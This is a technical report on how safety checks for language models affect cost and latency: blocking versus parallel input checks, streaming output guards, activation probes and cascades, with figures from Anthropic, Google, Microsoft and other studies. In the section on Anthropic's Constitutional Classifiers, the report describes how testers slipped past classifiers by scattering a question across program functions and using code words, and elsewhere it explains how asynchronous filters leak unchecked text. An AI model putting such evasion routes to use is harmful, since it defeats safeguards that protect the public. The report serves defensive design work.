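Epoch AI gives prices for an example request to Claude Opus 5 with 100,000 tokens of stored context, 1,000 new tokens and a 1,000-token answer. Reading the prompt costs 5.625 cents and writing the answer costs 2.5 cents, a total of 8.125 cents. Suppose a company handles a million such requests and its check flags 2% of them, the rate in NVIDIA's example. Suppose also that the check finishes before the model starts writing, and that the provider still charges for reading the prompt.

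Each flagged request then wastes 5.625 cents, so the 20,000 flagged requests cost the company $1,125, about 1.4% more than it would pay in total with a blocking check. If the check takes 150 ms, the other 980,000 requests each finish 150 ms sooner. That saves users about 41 hours of waiting in total, at a cost of roughly 0.1 cents per request.

The result changes if the check flags more requests, or if the software doesn't cancel the model's call:

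| Share of requests flagged | Waste per million requests, call cancelled before the answer starts | Waste per million requests, call never cancelled | Cost of the time saved, per approved request, with cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,125 | $1,625 | 0.1 cents |
| 10% | $5,625 | $8,125 | 0.6 cents |
| 30% | $16,875 | $24,375 | 2.4 cents |

Cancelling saves less than a third of the waste here because most of the cost comes from reading the long prompt. With a short prompt and a long answer, cancelling would save nearly all of the waste. The speed of the check matters little in this example, since a slow check that let the model write 45 tokens before cancellation would add only about 0.1 cents to each flagged request. Reasoning models can waste more because providers generally charge for reasoning tokens as output.

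False alarms can easily make up most of the flagged requests. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and a check catches all of them but also flags 3% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 4% of all requests, and about three quarters of the discarded work was for harmless requests. Uniphore advises setting request checks to miss as few harmful requests as possible and accepting more false alarms, because a false alarm only leads the agent to ask the caller for clarification. In a parallel design, each false alarm also discards work that the company has paid for.

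### When to check first

At a 2% flag rate, most companies would probably pay 0.1 cents to save a user 150 ms. They might hesitate at 2.4 cents, which is 30% of what the request itself costs. A public chatbot that attracts many jailbreak attempts could have a flag rate high enough to cost that much, and so could a narrow-purpose assistant whose check rejects every off-topic question. The case for blocking is also stronger with expensive models, because the waste grows with the price of a call while the time saved stays the same.

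Writer also argues that checking first lets rejected requests finish sooner, because the model never runs. That advantage depends on how the parallel mode handles rejections. Writer's own parallel mode waits for both the model and the check, so a rejected request can take as long as an accepted one. NVIDIA's software sends the refusal as soon as the check fails, so a refusal takes no longer than it would with a blocking check.

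The case for checking first is strongest for agents whose tools can act before the check finishes. If the software can't delay those actions, it is worth waiting a few hundred milliseconds to make sure that a rejected request changes nothing.

Running very fast checks in parallel saves little time. Yang's rules for commands took 1.72 ms, which no user would notice. A system can therefore run its rules first, then start a slower guard model alongside the main one. If the rules take 2 ms, the guard 150 ms and the main model 600 ms, a harmless request takes 602 ms. The rules also stop the most obvious attacks before the main model starts working on them.

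## Can an answer be checked while it is being shown?

A model writes its answer over several seconds, so a safety check can read the beginning while the model is still writing the rest. Waiting for the whole answer would take away the benefit of streaming. The designer has to choose how much text the check reads at a time, and whether the user sees that text before or after it is checked.

### Three ways to release a streamed answer

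The model in the earlier example produces its first token after 600 ms and finishes its answer after 4 seconds. We can assume that it writes 50 tokens a second and that each check takes 150 ms.

The simplest way is to hold the whole answer, which delays the first text to 4,150 ms.

The second way is to hold and check one chunk at a time. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models, does this by default. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the guardrails collect one or more pieces of the response and scan them before sending them to the user. The Azure OpenAI service has the same default, and Microsoft's *Content streaming* explains that the text then arrives in buffer-sized chunks instead of token by token. With 25-token chunks, the model finishes the first at 1,080 ms and the user sees it at 1,230 ms. The model writes the second chunk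 while the check runs on the first, so the answer still ends at 4,150 ms.

Both companies also offer a third option, an asynchronous check. If the check finds a problem in text that has already been sent, Bedrock blocks the chunks that follow and Azure ends the stream.

| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer ends | Text shown before its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 4,150 ms | 4,150 ms | None |
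| Hold chunks of 25 tokens | 1,230 ms | 4,150 ms | None |
| Release at once, check every 25 tokens | 600 ms | 4,000 ms | Up to about 32 tokens |

The last two rows differ by the same 630 ms, made up of 480 ms to fill the chunk after its first token and 150 ms to check it. If the system holds the chunk until it is checked, the user waits 630 ms longer for the first text. If it releases the text at once, a harmful word at the start of a chunk stays on the screen for 630 ms before the stream stops, and the model adds another sentence or two in that time.

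Holding chunks delays a person reading a screen only at the start. Someone who reads four words a second needs almost five seconds to read 25 tokens, and the next chunk arrives after half a second. The reader waits an extra 630 ms for the first chunk but doesn't have to wait for later ones. A first chunk of ten tokens would shorten that delay, and the first text would appear at 930 ms.

Real services can be slower. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, describes streaming from Azure as "slow and in big chunks" and cites users' reports that switching the filter to asynchronous mode solves the problem. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer whose stream had stalled made the same change and reported that the model "started responding in lightning speed".

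### How much text gets out before a stop

The setting, which that developer had not heard of before, speeds up the stream but can also let users see text that breaks the rules. In asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees that the stop signal will come within about 1,000 characters of that text. An English word takes up about six characters, counting the space, so the user may have about 170 words, a long paragraph, on the screen by then. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes that much in about five seconds.

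A person reading four words a second would have read only about 20 of those words by the time the signal came, but the rest stay on the screen until the application removes them.

A short answer can finish streaming before the filter has finished checking it. Microsoft's documentation includes the recorded stream of a reply, a little over 500 characters long, to the question "What is color?" The filter's last message, which clears the final part of the text, comes after the message that marks the end of the answer. If that part had broken a rule, the filter would have flagged it only after the whole answer had been sent.

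AWS doesn't say how far Bedrock's scan can fall behind. It warns that Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode, because masking has to happen before the text is sent.

When Microsoft (2023) announced the asynchronous filter, customers had to apply for it, and Microsoft approved only those it trusted, for uses such as summarising, search and writing code. Any customer can now turn it on. Microsoft suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. A developer who turns it on only to fix a slow stream may not have considered whether it suits their application.

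How quickly and how often the guard can read determines whether a check reads 25 tokens at a time or may be 250 tokens late.

### Guards built for unfinished text

An ordinary guard model is badly suited to checking an answer chunk by chunk. It returns one verdict on a whole text, so it has to reread the answer from the beginning each time a new chunk arrives. For an answer of 1,024 tokens in chunks of 32, it would read 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times the length of the answer.

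Checking an answer while it is being shown also leads to more mistakes. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, trained Llama Guard 4 further on model answers and then tested it on similar ones. Its F1 was 84.2 when it judged finished answers. When it judged the unfinished answer every ten tokens, and a single flag was enough to count the answer as unsafe, its F1 fell to 74.3. Each extra reading gives the guard another chance to raise a false alarm.

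The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces Stream Qwen3Guard, a language model with small classifiers attached to its last layer. It saves its computation on earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to reread them. As each new token arrives, it rates the text as safe, controversial or unsafe. It flags the answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, to avoid reacting to a single odd word.

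Training such a guard requires knowing where the harm begins in each harmful answer, which few datasets record. The Qwen team located this point automatically by cutting each answer off after every token, having several models continue it, and counting how many continuations were harmful or controversial. If at least 85% were, another model read only the text up to that token and judged whether it was already unsafe. The team marked the first token that met both conditions as the start of the harm.

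Human annotators marked the sentence where the harm began in each of 813 harmful answers, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. On finished English answers, its F1 was two to three points lower than that of the version that reads the whole text. Hidden reasoning was harder to check because models write it in a rambling style. In answers that included it, the guard found the harm within the first 128 tokens only about two thirds of the time.

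### Waiting for the end of a sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions, so its guard waits for the end of each sentence or clause. A buffer holds the new piece while the guard judges everything up to that point, and the user sees the piece only if it passes. While the guard checks, the main model writes the next piece into the buffer.

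How much delay this adds depends on whether the guard is faster than the model. If the model takes a time *c* to write each chunk, the check takes *g*, and the answer has *n* chunks, then the end of the answer arrives late by

added delay = *g* + (*n* − 1) × max(0, *g* − *c*)

The first term is the time it takes to check the last chunk, which adds delay because the model has nothing left to write while the check runs. The second term is zero as long as the guard keeps up with the model.

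Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying recorded answers at different speeds. An average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 ms. If the model stopped writing during every check, the 16 checks would add 576 ms. Running them alongside the model added only 36 ms at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model needs 31 ms per chunk, slightly less than the guard, and the delay rose to 102.5 ms. (The formula gives 107 ms.)

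These figures describe the end of the answer, but the first text is also late because the user has to wait for the first chunk to fill. For the model that writes 50 tokens a second, waiting for ten tokens and a check would delay the first text from 600 ms to 816 ms.

The guard also saves work when an answer is harmful, because the model can stop early. Compared with a check on the finished answer, SentGuard saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer, depending on the test. On the test with the largest saving, it needed less than 5% of the answer. At 50 tokens a second, 451 tokens take about nine seconds to generate.

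Yu and colleagues' own results give only limited support to their argument about single tokens. On the four tests they took from other researchers, SentGuard wrongly flagged an average of 8.1% of safe answers, and the larger version of Stream Qwen3Guard flagged 8.5%. SentGuard had a clearer lead in catching harmful answers early. It caught 91% within two sentences, compared with 78% for Stream Qwen3Guard. Much of SentGuard's early detection came from training on unfinished answers. On one of the tests, a version trained only on complete answers caught 61% within two sentences instead of 89%.

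### Forecasting harm

If a system shows text as soon as it is generated, a guard that waits until the text is clearly harmful will always let some of the harmful text through. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to estimate what is likely to come next. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no dangerous information yet, but most continuations of it would.

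StreamGuard was trained on answers cut off at many points. For each point, four models wrote four continuations each, a safety model scored the 16 results, and the average score became the training target. StreamGuard learned to predict this average from the unfinished text, so it doesn't write any continuations when it is in use.

On the Qwen team's 813 harmful answers, the largest StreamGuard model raised its first flag by the end of the harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9% entirely. Stream Qwen3Guard, a model of the same size, did so in 89.9% of cases and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of safe answers to alarming-sounding questions, so StreamGuard's gain didn't come from flagging more safe answers.

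Detecting harm by the end of the sentence is soon enough if the system holds each sentence until it is complete. If the system shows each token as soon as it is generated, the user may have read most of the sentence by then. The test also provides little evidence about answers that start well and turn harmful later, because the harmful sentence comes first in 91% of the examples.

StreamGuard and the guards it was compared with took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision. That is fast enough to judge each token before the main model finishes the next one, even when that model is Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which needed about 10 ms per token.

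### Checking every token before release

Wei and colleagues propose ADTGuard, a kind of probe that reads the main model's internal activations instead of running a separate language model. For each token, it selects the four layers that seem most informative, combines information from them with a running summary of the answer, and produces a risk score before the token is sent.

The check took 2.33 ms per token on an A800, a data-centre GPU. The main model took 19.32 seconds to write 1,024 tokens without the guard and 21.71 seconds with it, which is 12.4% longer. The delays add up because the checks and the writing take turns. But the first token is only a few milliseconds late, and the text still appears at 47 tokens a second, many times faster than people read.

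Wei and colleagues trained a separate ADTGuard for each set of test answers, using examples from the same collection. When both guards were trained this way, ADTGuard scored higher than Stream Qwen3Guard on four of the five sets. A company whose traffic differs from the guard's training examples should expect a lower score.

### How to read HaloGuard 2.0's timings

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the most detailed timings for a separate token-by-token guard. The guard has 0.8 billion parameters. It reads its instructions and the user's prompt once, then takes one step for each token of the answer.

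On an otherwise idle H100, the guard took 22.2 ms per step when it checked a single answer. When it checked 64 answers at once, each step took 23.7 ms and processed one token from each answer. Lenin and colleagues divide 23.7 ms by 64 and report 0.37 ms per token.

This figure measures throughput, as does the 25 ms that Islam and colleagues reported for batches of 50 prompts. One GPU takes in 64 tokens together and returns all 64 verdicts 23.7 ms later, so it can check about 2,700 tokens a second.

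The step takes about as long for one answer as for 64 because the GPU spends most of that time launching many small operations and very little of it on arithmetic. Lenin and colleagues expect a standard technique for launching these operations together to make the step much shorter for a single answer.

They also point out that the guard scores one token while the main model writes the next, and conclude that it adds latency only when its step takes longer than the model's. That is correct for the pace of the text, but if the system holds each token until it has a score, every token, including the first, arrives one guard step late. With a model that takes 25 ms per token, the user sees text at the usual speed, shifted by 23.7 ms, which nobody would notice.

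The lag grows when the model is faster than the guard. The formula for sentences applies here too, with a single token as the chunk:

| Main model's time per token | Guard falls behind by | Lag at the 500th token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0 | 24 ms |
| 25 ms | 0 | 24 ms |
| 20 ms | 3.7 ms per token | 1.9 seconds |
| 10 ms | 13.7 ms per token | 6.9 seconds |

The first and last rows roughly match the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 that Kavumba and colleagues used for comparison. The guard can keep up with at most 42 tokens a second. The model in this report's running example writes 50, so the guard would gradually fall behind.

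In a system that shows text as soon as it is generated, this lag means users see text before the guard has checked it. With the fastest model in the table, the guard would have checked only about 210 of the 500 tokens by the time the answer was complete.

The lag doesn't have to grow. A language model can read several tokens in one pass, so a guard that has fallen behind could read all the waiting tokens at its next step. If reading several tokens still took about 24 ms, the lag would never exceed two steps, or roughly 50 ms. The guard would then be checking short chunks instead of single tokens.

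The rule for flagging an answer can add a little more delay. HaloGuard stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row each score at least 0.70. When the second condition stops an answer, the first of the two tokens has already passed its own check and been shown. To avoid showing that token, the system would have to hold each token until it had scored the next one.

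### When later words change the meaning

All these guards have to judge text whose meaning may depend on words that the model hasn't written yet. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that opens by saying what a person would first need to synthesise a compound. It could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a recipe. A guard that stops the answer there may cut off a chemistry lesson, but if it waits until the meaning is clear, the user may already have part of the recipe.

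A faster guard doesn't help when the words that would show whether an answer is safe haven't been generated yet. Holding text back in chunks helps only if the chunk is long enough to include those words.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often the problem leads to false alarms in *FreoStream*. They describe guards that react to the word "overdose" in a passage about preventing overdoses. On GPT-4o's answers to four collections of sensitive but harmless requests, the small version of Stream Qwen3Guard caused a refusal in 28.4% of cases, compared with 17.1% for a guard of the same size and family that read the finished answers. The two guards also had different training, which may account for some of the difference, but the result suggests that many of the false alarms would disappear if the guard could wait for the full answer.

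FreoStream adds a second check before stopping an answer. When the token-by-token guard flags something, the same small model, with an additional set of trained weights, writes a short prediction of how the answer will continue, reasons about the answer and the prediction together, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The share of harmless requests refused fell from 28.4% to 7.2%, lower than for any guard in the comparison that read finished answers.

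A second check that can only overrule flags will sometimes overrule a correct one. With it, 12.5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 12.0% without it. The increase is small, and FreoStream still did better than the original guard, against which 17.2% succeeded, because Wang and colleagues had also improved the first stage's training.

The second opinion takes time because the model has to write it out. If it wrote 200 tokens at 3 ms each, the speed of StepGuard, it would need 600 ms. The first guard keeps reading meanwhile, and Wang and colleagues report that the total running time hardly changed. They don't specify whether the system holds the suspicious text or shows it during this time. If the system holds it, the user sees a pause of about half a second, and only in answers that the first guard has flagged. If the system shows it, the user sees about 30 more tokens of text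 that the first guard has already flagged as unsafe. Holding the text looks like the better choice, since most answers would never pause.

Lenin and colleagues approached the problem through the training data after finding that the first version of their guard made little use of the answers. Nearly 98% of the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the question and ignoring the answer. When they tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one harmful, it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs.

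They then trained it further on about 106,000 new answers. Each safe answer was paired with a harmful answer to the same prompt, and about half of the harmful ones began harmlessly. False alarms on six tests fell by 38%, and the average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, about the same as for the best guards that read finished answers. But on WildGuardTest, the guard still missed 30% of the harmful answers.

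This finding also casts some doubt on the results of other streaming guards. A guard that reacts to the question will flag a harmful answer very early, which looks like quick detection on tests where almost every harmful answer is harmful from the start. Pairs of answers like these would show whether the guard is responding to the answer rather than the question.

### Withdrawing text that the user has seen

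If text is sent before it is checked, the application has to deal with any text that later fails the check. In a recorded example in Microsoft's documentation, a user asks GPT-3.5 Turbo for the lyrics of the Beatles song "Hey Jude". The filter finds nothing wrong with the request, and the model starts sending the lyrics one word at a time, with no filter results attached. Then two messages arrive that contain no new text. The first reports no hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm between characters 65 and 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt. The second reports protected material in the same stretch, and the stream ends.

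By then the service had sent almost 1,000 characters, or about 165 words. The filter worked as Microsoft describes, but the user still received much of what it was meant to block.

The service can't remove the text itself. It sends a signal with the positions of the affected characters, and the company's own application has to delete them from the screen. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers build this removal step, and advises those who can't to use the default mode. If the application doesn't act on the signal, the answer breaks off but the lyrics stay on the screen.

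Even when the application removes the text, the benefit to the user depends on the kind of harm. If an assistant recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and the check catches the mistake two seconds later, replacing the text with a correction may well prevent the harm, because the user hasn't acted on the advice yet. If the answer contains another customer's address, the user has already seen it, and removal only makes it harder to copy. An insult or a graphic description does its harm as soon as someone reads it. If the assistant speaks its answer aloud, the application can't remove what the user has already heard.

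Withdrawing harmful text does very little against a user who wants it, because the text has already reached their computer, where a simple program can save each piece as it arrives. Such a user could collect up to 1,000 characters before each stop, then ask for the next part. Of these arrangements, only holding the text until the verdict keeps it from them.

Withdrawal also affects people who have done nothing wrong. A false alarm from an asynchronous check removes a useful answer while the user is reading it, perhaps with a notice that it was unsafe, whereas one from a held check results in a refusal or a shortened answer. An application could soften this by temporarily hiding the text and running a slower second check, as FreoStream does, before deciding whether to restore it.

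Late detection can also have legal consequences for the company. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what its models write, but warns that this promise may not cover protected material that the filter flags only after it has been sent, as happened with the lyrics.

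## Can checks be made cheap enough that waiting hardly matters?

If a check took a millisecond or two, a system could hold every piece of text until the result arrived and nobody would notice. But making a separate guard model that fast is hard. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, timed a small language model on Nvidia's B300 and attribute more than a millisecond of the time per token to the software around the model, regardless of the model's size. Their company, Exstill, is designing a chip that avoids this delay. They estimate that it would return a guard model's result in a millisecond or less, but nobody has manufactured it yet.

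Two other methods work on existing hardware. A probe makes a second language model unnecessary, and a cascade runs one only on suspicious cases.

### Reading the model's own activations

The numbers that a language model computes in each of its layers, called activations, carry much of the meaning of the text so far, often including whether it is harmful. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

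*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations for the current token, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts any number into a number between 0 and 1. Developers set *w* and *b* by training on labelled examples, without changing the main model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much computation the probe needs for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

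To keep a single odd word from stopping an answer, Cunningham and colleagues smooth the score. If *z* is the total before σ converts it, the probe in training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In deployment they use an exponential moving average instead:

*e*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*e*ₜ₋₁

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest token counts. The software then has to store only one number per answer instead of the last 16 scores.

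Smoothing a check's scores over 16 tokens causes a lag that faster hardware can't remove. At 50 tokens a second, those tokens take 320 ms to write, so a harmful passage may run for several words before the average score crosses the threshold.

The training also has to deal with harmful answers that begin harmlessly, because each example has one label for the whole exchange. If a harmful and a harmless answer share an opening, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues give most of the weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. This weighting mostly discounts the harmless opening of a harmful answer but heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless one.

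In a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. That rate was almost as low as with a guard built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small language model, and lower than with a guard a third of that size. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the guard models tended to make different mistakes, so averaging the scores of a probe and a guard stopped more attacks than averaging those of two guards.

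### A cheap check in front of an expensive one

In a cascade, the cheap check reads all the traffic and sends the suspicious part to the expensive one. If the first check costs *c*₁, the second costs *c*₂, and the first escalates a share *r* of the traffic, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *r* × *c*₂

The first check can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it only asks for a second opinion and doesn't refuse anything.

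Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two guard models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. On average, the cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as the second guard alone, and the first guard accounted for 77% of that total. Reducing the second guard's compute would have saved little. Replacing the first guard with a probe removed most of the total.

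### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

This cascade came out of a longer effort at Anthropic to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. They trained one classifier to read the request and another to score the answer token by token, so the answer could still stream.

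In an automated test, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, and the share of production traffic refused rose by 0.38 percentage points.

Testers later found ways around this design. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Anthropic's next version used a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the checks needed 50% more computation. The two cascades then brought the cost down:

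| System | Computation for the checks | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two guard models in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

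The first row shows Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt version of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from Sharma and colleagues' figure. If the rebuilt version's checks also use 23.7% as much computation as the main model, the latest checks would use about 0.8%.

The last system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the guard model. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the guard model's.

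It also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per thousand attempts compared with 0.019 for the first system. But that rate reflects a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. The first system's rate would have produced three or four, so luck could account for much of the difference. There is no sign in these results that the cheaper checks weakened the system, but there is too little data to establish that it became stronger.

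### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. These probes read only the user's input, using activations from one layer in the middle of the model.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects, and an attacker can hide one harmful request in a prompt that long. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt will almost certainly miss the request, because 100 harmful tokens are only about 0.01% of a million. A probe that takes the highest score instead can flag harmless prompts, because a few of a million harmless tokens will probably score high by chance.

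Kramár and colleagues chose one probe for further tests. It averages the scores within every window of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, and then takes the highest average.

| Check | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
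| Chosen probe, highest average in a ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted-average probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a guard | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The chosen probe was trained only on short prompts. Anthropic's probe comparison doesn't show how well the company's own smoothing would work on exchanges longer than 20,000 tokens, because Cunningham and colleagues cut them off at that length.

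Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the rest. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. It could match Flash's accuracy at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

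### Less computation can still mean waiting

The percentages for Anthropic and Google measure computation, which determines how much hardware a company needs. They don't measure how long a user waits. A guard model on its own GPU can add a lot of computation without adding any delay, as in Min and colleagues' tests. A cascade can add less than 1% to computation and still make some users wait.

Suppose that every request takes 600 ms, that the probe adds no time, and that the second check takes 400 ms. If the system escalates 5.5% of requests and holds them for the verdict, the average wait rises by 0.055 × 400 = 22 ms. Users wouldn't notice an extra 22 ms, but the delay falls entirely on the escalated requests. Out of 1,000 requests, 945 still take 600 ms and 55 take a full second.

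Companies often judge a service by its 95th percentile (p95), the time within which 95% of requests finish. Here the 950th fastest request is one of the slow ones, so the p95 rises by the full 400 ms:

| Share escalated | Average | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 ms | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| 0.2% | 601 ms | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| 4.5% | 618 ms | 600 ms | 1,000 ms |
| 5.5% | 622 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |
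| All requests | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |

Going from 4.5% to 5.5% hardly changes the average but adds 400 ms to the p95. Real response times vary, so the jump would be less sharp, but an average would still hide most of it.

The share escalated also depends on what people ask. In *PGuard*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a guard from Alibaba that reads the main model's activations and can pass flagged cases to a second model. Versions for two small models flagged about 0.2% of answers to Alpaca, a collection of simple instructions, but between 4.4% and 5.4% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A company that measured its p95 on simple instructions could therefore find it higher after launch.

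Some users will wait longer than others. Anthropic's cascade screens for dangerous chemistry, biology and nuclear physics, and its probe tends to flag harmless science. Someone planning a holiday may never trigger the second check, while a biology teacher may trigger it several times in one conversation. The relevant delay for the teacher is closer to 400 ms than to 22 ms.

One way to shorten these waits is to design a second stage that needs little more computation than the first. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a cascade inside the probe. It starts with the linear formula and stops if the probability is close to 0 or 1. If the result is uncertain, it adds a term for combinations of two activations, then three, and so on. Every term uses activations that the main model has already computed, so even difficult prompts don't require a second language model.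 On harmful prompts, the cascade performed about as well as the complete formula and used only slightly more computation on average than a linear probe. However, every stage is limited to the information in the main model's activations.

OpenAI sometimes lets the answer continue while the slow check runs. Its second stage is Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, small, fast classifiers first pick out content about subjects such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* adds that the company runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously in some circumstances to keep the product fast while still being able to step in.

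OpenAI's fast classifiers have an easier task than Anthropic's probe, because they only have to recognise that a conversation is about biology, while the probe has to recognise a likely attempt to get forbidden information. A topic filter should miss fewer attacks that are openly about biology, but it sends every ordinary biology question to the slow model. That makes it more attractive to run the slow model asynchronously, since holding every answer until it finished would delay many harmless users.

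If the second stage runs asynchronously and takes 400 ms, a user whose conversation is escalated would see about 20 unchecked tokens at 50 tokens a second. The software also has to stop the answer promptly once the verdict arrives. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, a bug in the software around the classifier let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag, so one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak even though the classifier had flagged the answers.

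### Making a probe run as fast as its arithmetic suggests

A probe's arithmetic takes almost no time on a GPU, but running it alongside the main model can still be slow. ADTGuard, a token-by-token probe, made answers take 12.4% longer, though it does more work than a linear probe. Lin, Wu and colleagues traced the overhead in PGuard to several causes and removed most of it.

The first cause was the time spent launching many small GPU operations, called kernels. This also slows HaloGuard. PGuard's nine classifiers for different kinds of risk together needed 18 small matrix multiplications, which Lin, Wu and colleagues combined into two larger ones.

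Reading the prompt caused the largest share of the delay. The main model processes many prompt tokens in parallel, but one version of PGuard keeps moving averages, which a simple program updates one token at a time. Because a moving average is a weighted sum of earlier values, Lin, Wu and colleagues rewrote the updates as a matrix multiplication that handles a block of tokens at once.

The main processor also had to stop and collect PGuard's scores before it could give the GPU more work. Lin, Wu and colleagues now copy the scores in the background. They also calculate a score only once every ten tokens, while still updating the moving averages at every token. This saves time, but it can delay a flag by up to nine tokens, or 180 ms at 50 tokens a second.

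Together, these changes cut the loss in output speed for the moving-average version from about 5% to 2% or less. Across all versions and three main models, the time to first token rose by at most 3.56% and the time per token by at most 3.07%. For a model that starts responding after 600 ms and finishes after 4 seconds, these maximum increases would delay the first text by about 21 ms and the end of the answer by roughly a tenth of a second. By comparison, running a second large guard model raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the main model alone.

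Careful scheduling also helps checks that don't use the main model's activations. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces T3, a check that learns only from safe text. Three small models convert new text into lists of numbers, and T3 flags the text if its numbers differ too much from those of the safe examples.

Ganguly and colleagues added T3 to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. T3 checked the answers every 20 tokens, running at the same time as the main model and on the same H200 GPU. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The increase probably came from T3 and the main model competing for the GPU, which gets worse under heavy load. When T3 ran after the answer was complete, it took 60 to 155 ms, all of which added to the wait.

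T3's accuracy varies greatly with the kind of harm. When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one collection, its better version flags only 2% of safe text. When set to catch 95% of the attacks in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it flags 45% of safe text. As the first stage of a cascade against such attacks, it would send almost half of harmless traffic to the slow check.

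### What a cheap first check can miss

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Lin, Wu and colleagues have to choose layers and train PGuard again for each new main model, even one from the same family. A company that releases a new model every few months can make this part of each release. Companies that use someone else's model through an online service usually can't see its activations, so they have to rely on the provider's probes or on checks that work on text, such as T3.

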